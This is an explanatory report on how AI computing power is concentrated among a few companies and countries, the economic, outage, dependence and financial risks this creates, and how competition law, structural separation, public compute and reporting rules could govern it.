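China's 10% is also higher than the 5% that its companies own in Epoch's ownership data, partly because those data exclude smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese companies' share to between 8% and 9%. Chinese companies can also use chips abroad through cloud services, which Epoch notes American export controls generally permit. None of the national figures count those chips as Chinese compute.

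China is even further behind in very large sites. It had three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

### One index, very different results

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred companies of equal size score 100. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, which gives:

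28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500, and the same five developers would have fallen below it.

The result depends mostly on counting only five companies, because even five with equal shares would score 2,000. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimates matters less, since the most unequal combination that the intervals allow scores about 2,800.

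The choice of market changes the result much more:

| Market | Shares at the end of 2025 | Index |
|---|---|---:|
| Compute used by the five developers | as in the calculation above | about 2,200 |
| All AI compute in operation, by user | the five developers together, 38% | about 330, if all other users are small |
| All AI compute, by owner | Google 25%, the four other hyperscalers together 46% | at least 1,150 |
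| All AI chips sold, by designer | Nvidia about 65%, Google about 20% | at least 4,600 |

The second row assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The third assumes that the four other hyperscalers had equal shares, which gives the lowest possible result.

The relevant market depends on what a customer could use instead. A developer that needs 100,000 chips in one place cannot rent the ones Meta uses for its advertisements, so the ownership figures overstate its choice of suppliers. A small company adapting an open-weight model needs few chips and can rent them from many cloud providers. The most useful concentration index for a new frontier developer would cover large clusters available for rent, but Epoch's ownership figures do not separate these from other computing capacity.

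American authorities use the index mainly to decide which mergers to treat with suspicion, and even a high value does not show that anyone has done harm. Under the 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market.

### Why so few companies own so much

The most obvious cause is cost. In March 2025, the world's leading AI supercomputer, Colossus 1, had about $7 billion worth of hardware. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Even the hyperscalers can barely pay for this expansion from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. High costs do not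 exclude every newcomer, though. xAI was founded in 2023, and its Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre the following year.

When chips are scarce, money is not enough, and companies that can order early and commit to large volumes have an advantage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a Broadcom executive who described TSMC's limited production capacity as a bottleneck. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, which keep the chips off the market for years. Newcomers must compete for what is left. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

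In-house chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium make the industry less dependent on Nvidia, but they also increase the share of compute that the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead over the other owners to its TPUs. Only very large companies can easily justify designing their own chips, because they can spread the design cost over millions of chips. This advantage will shrink if Google's chips become widely available to outside buyers, and Broadcom already plans to sell TPUs to Anthropic.

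The large cloud companies have also invested in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. This money helps the developers pay for chips, and much of it can return to the investors as rent. The cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million from such sales in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. These ties make it harder for an independent cloud to win the largest customers, but they are not exclusive. By May 2026, OpenAI had also signed contracts with Amazon and Google, and Anthropic was renting from CoreWeave and SpaceXAI.

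### How much compute is beyond the leaders' control?

The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that chips took three months to install, which means 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. The medians in the September table add up to 38% of those 16 million. If installation took six months, about 12 million were running and the five developers' share was just over half. The remaining compute served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, robotics and biology.

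This reserve may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by 33% each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch expected the two companies' share to grow, but it does not offer these figures as a forecast because two or three years of data are too few to establish a trend.

Open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, are the strongest evidence that a large share of compute is not essential. They have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), although the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In Epoch's tests, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Chinese developers have achieved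 this with a small fraction of the world's chips, even counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

A four-month lag does not show that the same developers could have reached the frontier first, because a follower can learn from published methods and the leaders' models, and so needs fewer resources. Even a good model also needs more compute for inference as it gains users. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and a different home market probably explain part of that difference, and a shortage of chips may explain some of it too.

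## What harm can concentrated computing power do?

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which can lead to harm in four ways, though it does no harm by itself. The owners can overcharge customers or drive out competitors. One technical fault can stop thousands of services at once. A country can lose access to compute it rents from abroad. The debt that pays for data centres can spread losses to people who never invested in AI. Engineers have documented large outages in detail, but the arguments about market power and national dependence rest mostly on economic reasoning.

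### A supplier that is also a competitor

Suppose a start-up sells software that drafts contracts. It rents servers from Google and pays for every request to Gemini, Google's AI model. Google, which also sells office software, could charge the start-up more, serve its own requests first when chips are scarce, or add a free contract-drafting tool to its office package. The start-up would lose customers even if Gemini worked perfectly.

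In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar compares this position with that of the American railways. A railway charged an Iowa farmer by weight and distance, could not tell which farms were the most profitable, and did not go into farming itself. Most of the gains from cheap transport therefore stayed with the farmers. Regulation was part of the reason, although it took about two decades after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 to become effective. An AI supplier has no regulator capping its prices, can see from its customers' requests which applications are growing quickly, and often already sells competing applications. Kshirsagar adds that Netflix ran its own code on the servers it rented from Amazon, whereas a company that builds on a rented model gets the core of its product from the supplier. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation,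 Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, likewise expect control of the infrastructure to determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future applications.

This shows that cloud owners have the means and a motive to favour their own models, but Kshirsagar documents no case in which one did. Some recent deals suggest that owners are willing to supply competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, and SpaceXAI rented Anthropic a whole data centre. An owner with spare chips may earn more by renting them to a competitor than it would gain by refusing. A small software company has much less to offer than Anthropic, so these deals are weak evidence of how it would be treated. Its best protection is probably an open-weight model that it can run on any cloud. Kshirsagar also sees such models as the main counterweight to cloud owners' power.

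### What expensive AI does to wages

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled what market power in AI could do to a whole economy. They assume the following:

- One foreign company supplies AI, and its fees leave the country. It can charge each firm a fixed access fee, and a usage fee for each unit of output.
- The country has two sectors, and neither of them exports. AI changes nothing in the first, which could be care work. In the second, which could be office services, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms enter as long as they can cover their costs.
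- An office-services firm either adopts AI or keeps its old method. If it adopts AI, it no longer needs unskilled workers.
- The displaced workers all find jobs in care, but each additional worker there produces less than the one before.

If AI arrives at a low price, office-services firms let their unskilled workers go. Those workers crowd into care work and push wages down. Office services become cheaper and more varied. The country as a whole gains under fairly mild conditions, but unskilled workers typically lose because cheaper services don't make up for their lower wages.

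If the supplier now raises its fees, firms don't rehire anyone, because AI still costs no more than the old method. In standard models of automation, higher fees would help displaced workers because firms would replace fewer people. Here, office services become more expensive, some firms close, and displaced workers can usually buy less than before. Athey and Scott Morton call the combination of displacement and higher fees "double harm". Market power causes only the harm from higher fees, since workers would be displaced even if AI suppliers competed fiercely.

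The supplier can raise its fees only until firms would rather return to the old method. That limit falls as AI spreads, because displaced workers become cheaper to hire. A monopolist typically charges up to the limit, so firms gain little from adopting AI and much of the saving goes abroad. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the supplier can raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton express the effect on the country's welfare as a product of three ratios:

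welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without AI)

Here α is the share of income that households spend on the automated sector, F is a firm's fixed cost at home, φ is the AI access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The middle ratio represents the variety lost when the access fee keeps firms out.

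Suppose households spend 40% of their income on office services and there is no access fee, so the middle ratio is 1. If AI halves unit costs and income stays the same, welfare rises by 32%, because 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32. If the usage fee is so high that unit costs fall by only 5%, the first ratio is about 1.02. A 3% drop in national income would then leave the country worse off than without AI.

The assumption of a single supplier is the hardest to accept, because several developers now compete and open-weight models limit what they can charge. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that open models could have this effect. The assumption that profits leave the country fits Portugal better than the United States, although they think it may also approximate a country where the profits reach few people. Some results also depend on the care sector. If it needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed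 proportions, a higher access fee can even benefit unskilled workers. Finally, the model is about the price of AI, so it applies to concentrated computing power only if the owners of the chips also control AI prices, or if a shortage of chips keeps competitors out.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) used American data to study how an AI company with social goals should set its prices. A company that cares about overall welfare as well as profit should price closer to cost. One that prioritises a stable labour market should charge more than a profit-maximising company in the short run, especially if its AI may displace people on low incomes. This result can be reconciled with the double harm if timing matters, because a high price can protect workers while firms are still deciding whether to automate but does little for workers afterwards.

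### One fault, thousands of services

Late on 19 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were updating the internet addresses of a database service in Northern Virginia. One program was unusually delayed and replaced the new addresses with an old list. The other then deleted that list because it was out of date. This left the service without an address, so other systems could not find it.

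AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains why a fault that engineers corrected in under three hours disrupted customers for 14 hours and 32 minutes. The software that manages AWS's physical servers relied on the DynamoDB database and had lost its connection to many of them. When the database came back, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts timed out. The engineers had no established procedure for this and had to improvise. Later, new servers came into use before their network connections were ready. They failed automatic health checks, so the system took working equipment out of service.

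Some of the effects went beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one common type of login could not query their Redshift data warehouses, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Virginia.

During the Amazon cloud outage, the outage-tracking website DownDetector received over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies, including Snapchat, the online broker Robinhood and McDonald's, whose app was affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) cites a later count of more than 17 million by the technology company Ookla. Both figures count reports, so they give only a rough idea of how many people the outage affected.

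The 14.5 hours of downtime amount to 0.17% of a year, and many companies that ran their own servers would probably do worse. But companies that share a cloud go down at the same time. If 2,500 companies each had their own data centre, and each data centre failed for 14.5 hours a year at random times, about four would be down at any given moment, and hardly anyone would notice. When they all share one cloud, people can lose access to their messages, brokerage accounts and school software on the same morning, even though no company has had more downtime than before.

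Customers can partly protect themselves. Servers already running in Virginia kept working, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But backups cost money, and a company deciding whether to buy one considers its own losses, not what happens when thousands of others fail at the same time.

The outage began in an ordinary database rather than an AI system, so it is evidence about clouds in general. Moving to another cloud is harder for AI because chips are scarce, which leaves little spare capacity. A second AI supplier may also be less of a backup than it appears, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. A bank that pays for both companies' models as a precaution could lose both through one fault at a cloud they share.

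### Countries that rent their compute

If a country's hospitals use a foreign company's model over the internet, they can lose access within minutes if the company withdraws the service, whether by choice or on its government's orders. If they run an open-weight model on rented foreign servers, they keep the model but can lose the machines. A country that owns its data centres can keep them running after a supplier stops delivering new chips, although it falls further behind as the old chips age.

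Imported AI can also harm a country even if its supply is never cut off. Athey and Scott Morton describe how adopting it may shut down domestic production, which is expensive to rebuild once skills and supplier networks are gone. The country then has no good alternative, so the foreign supplier can charge more. They also consider that a hostile trading partner might gain control of the supplier and use it to weaken local industry instead of to make money.

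Europe owns little of the compute it might need. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers and Chinese companies held about 76% of the world's AI compute. European owners held at most part of the remaining 24%, since some of it belonged to other American companies such as SpaceXAI. Even Mistral, a leading European developer, turned to Microsoft for infrastructure in 2024.

Lower-income countries are in a weaker position. The United States and China have received about 82% of the compute added since 2022. The other 18% is shared by nearly four-fifths of the world's population, including rich countries such as Japan and Germany. Athey and Scott Morton say that global suppliers may not adapt their products to small markets, which would leave those markets with less competition than the number of suppliers suggests. They also expect some traded services, such as outsourced call centres,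 to shrink. A country that relies partly on call centres could then lose some of its export income just when it needs that income to pay for imported AI.

These figures are stronger evidence of dependence than of harm. The closest example of a real cut-off is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which has had mixed results so far. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with few chips, but they could draw on domestic chip designers, smuggled chips and foreign clouds, and countries such as Kenya or Portugal could not count on having all three.

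Countries still have a good case for renting computing power. Most import aircraft and medicines because making their own would cost far more, and the same may be true of compute. A national data centre would not make a country independent, since it would almost certainly contain chips from Taiwan, but it would give the government months or years to find another supplier.

### Debt, circular deals and a possible bust

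West (2026) testified to the US Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Borrowing pays for a growing part of the expansion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates bonds issued by hyperscalers for AI will more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, or around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

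Bonds are only the most visible part of the largest cloud companies' financial exposure. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, which includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as existing debt. The figure measures what the companies have promised, not expected losses.

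The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when a supplier helps pay for its own sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on renting the company's chips. The cloud company reports $5 billion in revenue, its shares in the developer rise in value as the developer grows, and lenders see both and agree to finance another data centre. If the developer then fails to find enough paying customers, the revenue disappears, the shares lose their value and the new data centre stands half empty, while the debt remains. All three losses have the same cause, but a lender who looked at each item separately would have thought the risk was spread. If customers do pay, the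 arrangement is ordinary supplier finance and does no harm.

Debt also affects who suffers in a crash. Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* cites the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's finding that bubbles threaten the whole economy mainly when credit funds them and the losses reach the banks. An AI crash would hit more lenders than the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, which was painful but did not bring down the financial system because it mostly hit shareholders.

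The damage so far is small. The Bank of England found that investors' changing expectations about AI had added to market volatility, but spillovers between markets had been limited and the British financial system had been resilient. It also credited AI investment with supporting global growth. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School thought that the largest technology companies were well insulated and that the wider danger depended on how much risk investors and suppliers took on.

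That insulation could increase concentration. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. There is some historical support for this warning. Kshirsagar recounts that American railways consolidated over a long period after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Telecommunications companies also merged after the crash of the early 2000s.

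In those cases the public at least kept the track and the fibre-optic cable, which stayed useful for decades. Kshirsagar expects less from an AI bust because he thinks AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, too short for newcomers to build much on what bankrupt owners leave behind. This looks too pessimistic, since Colossus 1 was about two years old when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. However, old chips are valuable during a shortage, and a bust would end the shortage. They would then be cheap, which would help universities and small companies, but frontier developers would still need new ones.

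Wheeler's prediction depends on the bust hurting smaller companies more than the largest ones, which is likely because the largest have other income. It also depends on competition authorities letting the largest companies buy what is left, which is a political choice.

### The case for a few large owners

Large AI companies have cost advantages. If training a model costs $1 billion, that is $1 per user for a company with a billion users and $100 per user for one with ten million. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) calls the familiar warning that a handful of dominant firms will control AI and stifle innovation "mostly wrong". Athey and Scott Morton accept part of this reasoning, noting that limiting profits too strictly might weaken the incentive to invest in frontier AI. But lower costs benefit customers only if competition forces the companies to pass them on.

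AI developers currently face plenty of competition. No developer has a secure lead in compute, and xAI owned the largest AI data centre within about a year of its founding. This competition is the best argument against the fear of monopoly prices, and it makes Athey and Scott Morton's single supplier seem unlikely for now. It does much less to reduce the other dangers, because five competing American companies are still subject to the same government and can still share a chip supplier, a lender or faulty software.

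Concentration may also make AI easier to oversee. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to deliver them. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a government has to deal with only a few suppliers. This argument is mainly about the supply chain, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) extends it to cloud companies, which could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators.

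The extension works best when the cloud company and the developer are independent of each other. Amazon could report that a customer has started an unusually large training run, but if Google trains a model in its own data centre, it would have to report on itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that developers' own data centres and exclusive partnerships complicate oversight, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing through compute. When there are only a few owners, they are easier to find and count, but each has more money and influence to resist oversight. Athey and Scott Morton expect this problem even with domestic companies, whose political power could make them harder to tax.

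## How could the concentration of computing power be governed?

Governments can stop a company from buying a rival or a supplier, punish it for abusing a dominant position, separate its cloud business from its AI business, build public data centres, or control who gets chips and cloud time. Only some of these tools reduce concentration, and one probably increases it. Competition law is the oldest of them, and authorities in the United States and Europe are using it to examine Nvidia.

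### Merger control and the Hugging Face deal

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Hugging Face runs the website where many developers download open-weight models. These models are probably a small company's best protection against the owners of large clouds, and the deal would give the leading chip designer control of the main site that distributes them.

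A merger review starts when one company gains control of another and the deal is big enough, but the United States and the EU measure size differently. The US threshold is based mainly on price, and companies must report most deals worth more than about $130 million. The EU threshold is based on revenue, and normally at least two of the companies must each have revenue above €250 million in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face's annual revenue is $150 million, so a purchase of the company for almost $13 billion can fall below the EU threshold.

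The US Department of Justice can ask a court to block a deal that may substantially lessen competition. The European Commission can prohibit a deal without going to court, or allow it on conditions, such as selling part of the business or keeping a service open to competitors. Merger control has stopped an Nvidia purchase before. Nvidia had agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, for $40 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other American competition authority, sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

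The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Bologa describes a second concern, that Nvidia could tie Hugging Face's users to its chips through CUDA, its programming software. Suppose Hugging Face offered a version of every new model tuned for Nvidia's chips on the first day, and a version for AMD's chips three weeks later. Start-ups could still buy from AMD, but those that needed new models quickly would have a good reason to choose Nvidia.

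Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers, as EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes. European officials are examining that pledge, and ten civil society organisations have asked them to investigate the deal because they fear that Europe would replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. A regulator could turn the promise into a binding condition, but it would be hard to enforce because Hugging Face could favour Nvidia through many small engineering decisions that each look reasonable.

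### The Run:ai case

The Commission's power to review a deal like this one may depend on a much smaller purchase, Nvidia's 2024 acquisition of Run:ai for $700 million. Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing jobs among AI chips. The purchase fell below both the EU's and Italy's merger notification thresholds.

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation also lets a member state refer a smaller deal to the Commission if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition (Debevoise, *Post-Illumina/Grail*, 2025). The Commission once encouraged member states to refer deals that they had no power to review themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this practice in September 2024, in a case about the American biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail. Italy, however, has a *call-in power*, which lets its competition authority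 demand to see certain deals below the usual thresholds. The authority called in the Run:ai purchase and referred it to the Commission.

Although the Commission approved the purchase without conditions, Nvidia still sued. Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* notes that this was the first referral the Commission had accepted since the Illumina judgment, so the case affects many future deals. According to the official notice on EUR-Lex, Nvidia argues that Italy's power is loosely defined, discretionary and usable after the event, so a referral based on it breaches general principles of EU law. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026) and is due to rule on 16 December.

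If Nvidia loses, any country with a call-in power can probably still refer the Hugging Face deal to the European Commission. If it wins, countries could continue to review such deals under their own laws, but the Commission might not be able to take over, and Nvidia could face several national reviews or none. A narrow judgment might settle only how Italy used its power. More and more European countries have introduced call-in powers, according to MLex. It quotes one defender of these powers who calls them "pro-business" and expects to have to rethink how authorities call in deals that affect the whole of Europe.

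### Deals that are not mergers

Merger control does not apply when a company grows by building its own capacity. Google became the largest owner of AI compute mostly by designing its own chips and installing them in its own data centres, and no authority had to approve that.

Merger control also has trouble with partnerships. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's agreement with Mistral in 2024 and decided that it was not a merger, because the two companies remained distinct. AI Now Institute's *Aggressively weaponizing scaled assets to lock in absolute advantage* accuses the CMA of having given up. It adds that even a deal that qualifies as a merger must also produce a significant share of a well-defined market. That is an obstacle for compute, where a concentration index can be 330 or 4,600 depending on which market an official chooses.

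In a *reverse acqui-hire*, the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its staff, but the company continues to exist. Two former shareholders of Groq, which designs AI chips, say that its directors handed its technology and engineers to Nvidia in this way for roughly $20 billion, without a shareholder vote. Their lawsuit, described in Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, concerns the price and the process. It does not address whether Nvidia absorbed a competitor, a question that matters more to everyone else. Authorities can treat such a deal as a merger if they look at what changed hands. The CMA did so in 2024 after Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, but it cleared the deal.

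### Abuse of dominance, and Europe's cloud investigations

Competition authorities can also act against a company that hasn't bought any others. Being dominant is legal, so an authority must prove that the company abused its position, for example by refusing to sell one product without another. The authority can then order the company to stop and impose a fine, and in serious cases seek a break-up.

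Competition investigations are slow compared with the growth of computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that the French competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and had almost completed its case by July 2026. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the world's AI compute increased almost thirty-fold in that time. Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the Justice Department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider practices for years. Bologa adds that the FTC is reportedly examining whether Arm uses its control of processor designs against companies it now competes with in data-centre chips.

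The EU wrote its Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 to avoid such delays. The Act imposes a fixed list of duties on *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that connect businesses with their customers, and the Commission doesn't first have to prove that a gatekeeper did harm. The Act presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It covers cloud computing, but these thresholds suit social networks better than cloud services, whose customers are mostly businesses.

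In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they miss the thresholds, aiming to finish within twelve months. A third investigation examines whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. A cloud company that becomes a gatekeeper has six months to comply. It must let customers move their data elsewhere, and must not use business customers' private data from its service to compete with them. The second duty would help a start-up that rents servers from a cloud company and fears that the company will copy its product.

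Neither duty requires a cloud company to lower its prices or share scarce chips. The investigations also leave out Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else but has a smaller share of the ordinary cloud market. A law aimed at the largest cloud providers can therefore miss the company that owns the most AI chips.

The CMA's own cloud inquiry found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out, technical obstacles, and Microsoft's licensing terms for people who run its software on other clouds. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies *strategic market status*, a designation under a 2024 British law that lets the CMA write rules of conduct for a particular company. In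 the EU, the Data Act will forbid switching charges from January 2027. Cheaper switching helps an ordinary business much more than a frontier developer that can find no other cloud with enough free chips.

Some people think authorities should leave AI markets alone for now. Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem, pointing to at least five frontier laboratories that keep overtaking each other (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about cloud computing, where CoreWeave is a recent entrant, and about chips, where Nvidia's success has attracted challengers. Barnett (2026) compares early intervention in generative AI with "precrime", punishing people for offences they have not yet committed.

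Baasch is right about models, but the five laboratories share many of their suppliers. ITIF's evidence is more relevant, since CoreWeave won OpenAI as a customer, but the hyperscalers' share of AI compute still rose while CoreWeave was growing. Barnett's objection is strongest against break-ups, which are hard to undo if the prediction is wrong. It is weaker against blocking a merger, where the authority has to predict the future whichever way it decides.

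### Separating clouds from AI businesses

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules set in advance will probably work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Important parts of the supply chain beneath AI models are stable enough for lawmakers to write rules, even though the models themselves change quickly, so they reject the common objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate. They draw on the law of railways, telephone networks and other utilities, and two tools from that law would change the market's structure most.

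*Structural separation* would prohibit a company from both owning the infrastructure and competing in the businesses that depend on it, forcing a sale or a spin-off. A *non-discrimination duty* would allow a company to do both but require it to serve competitors on the same terms as itself, with published prices and an equal place in the queue. Either rule would apply to a whole category of companies, such as cloud owners above a certain size, without an authority having to show that a company had treated anyone unfairly.

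No government has imposed either on AI clouds, so the evidence comes from other industries. In 1906 the US Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because some railways owned coal mines and could squeeze out independent ones. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, which greatly weakened the ban. A law separating clouds from AI developers would need to cover shareholdings from the start, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold stakes in the developers that rent computing power from them.

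If such a law split Google's data centres from Google DeepMind, DeepMind would become a tenant, like Anthropic, and the data-centre company would have no motive to favour Gemini. Anthropic has reached the frontier while owning hardly any chips, so separation need not ruin a developer. It would have real drawbacks, though, because Google designs its chips and models together and pays for both from its other businesses. A stand-alone data-centre company would have to borrow more, and the Bank of England is already worried about the debt used to finance AI.

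Separation would also leave chip ownership as concentrated as before. It would remove a conflict of interest, but would not reduce the risk of shared outages or countries' dependence on foreign clouds.

Non-discrimination is less drastic, but harder to apply when chips are scarce. If two developers both want the last 100,000 chips, charging them the same price does not settle who gets them. First come, first served would favour companies that signed long contracts years ago, and an auction would favour the richest. A regulator could reserve part of each large cluster for smaller customers, but it would then be deciding which companies get to train large models.

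Narechania and Sitaraman also claim that regulation can help downstream innovation, and that open-source development is an imperfect substitute for other competition. The second claim is convincing for computing power, because an open model still needs machines to run on.

### Public computing power

A government that cannot or will not break up private holdings of computing power can set up a public computing programme, which imposes no obligations on private owners. Universities and small companies apply by describing their projects, and a panel decides which applicants get free or low-cost time on a machine.

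In the United States, the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. In early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were together spending more than that on data centres every two days. The National Science Foundation has run a NAIRR pilot since January 2024, partly with computing time donated by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, so part of the public alternative depends on the private owners of computing power. California's planned cluster, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. The state law SB 53 requires a consortium to design it and report by January 2027, but only if the state budget funds the work, and the law does not set the cluster's size.

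The EU has gone further. By late 2025 it had chosen 19 *AI factories*, which are public supercomputing centres with services for researchers and start-ups. It also plans *gigafactories*, built with private partners, and in early 2025 the Commission said that each would have about 100,000 of the most advanced chips. A current Nvidia chip counts as between two and two and a half H100s, which allows a rough comparison:

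| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|
| Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer in 2025 | about 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany, part of an EU AI factory | about 24,000 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 200,000–250,000 |
| Compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| Chips Google owned at the end of 2025 | about 5 million |

JUPITER has about half a percent of Google's capacity. Ten gigafactories would have 2 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, up to half of what Google already had in 2025. By the time anyone could build them, the private fleets would be several times larger. A single gigafactory would still matter if it worked on one project, because it could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two days. Public programmes, however, usually divide their capacity among hundreds of users.

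Public compute therefore does little to reduce concentration. It may even increase concentration in chip design, because both machines in the table use Nvidia chips and the gigafactories probably will too. But it lets researchers outside AI companies test models and publish their findings, and it gives a country some machines that a foreign supplier cannot switch off.

### Reports and customer checks

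President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about two things. One was any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was any computing cluster in a single location that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the second threshold comes to about 50,000 chips:

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000

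The order required companies to supply information but gave no one the power to stop a training run or a purchase. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A related proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without putting the proposal into force.

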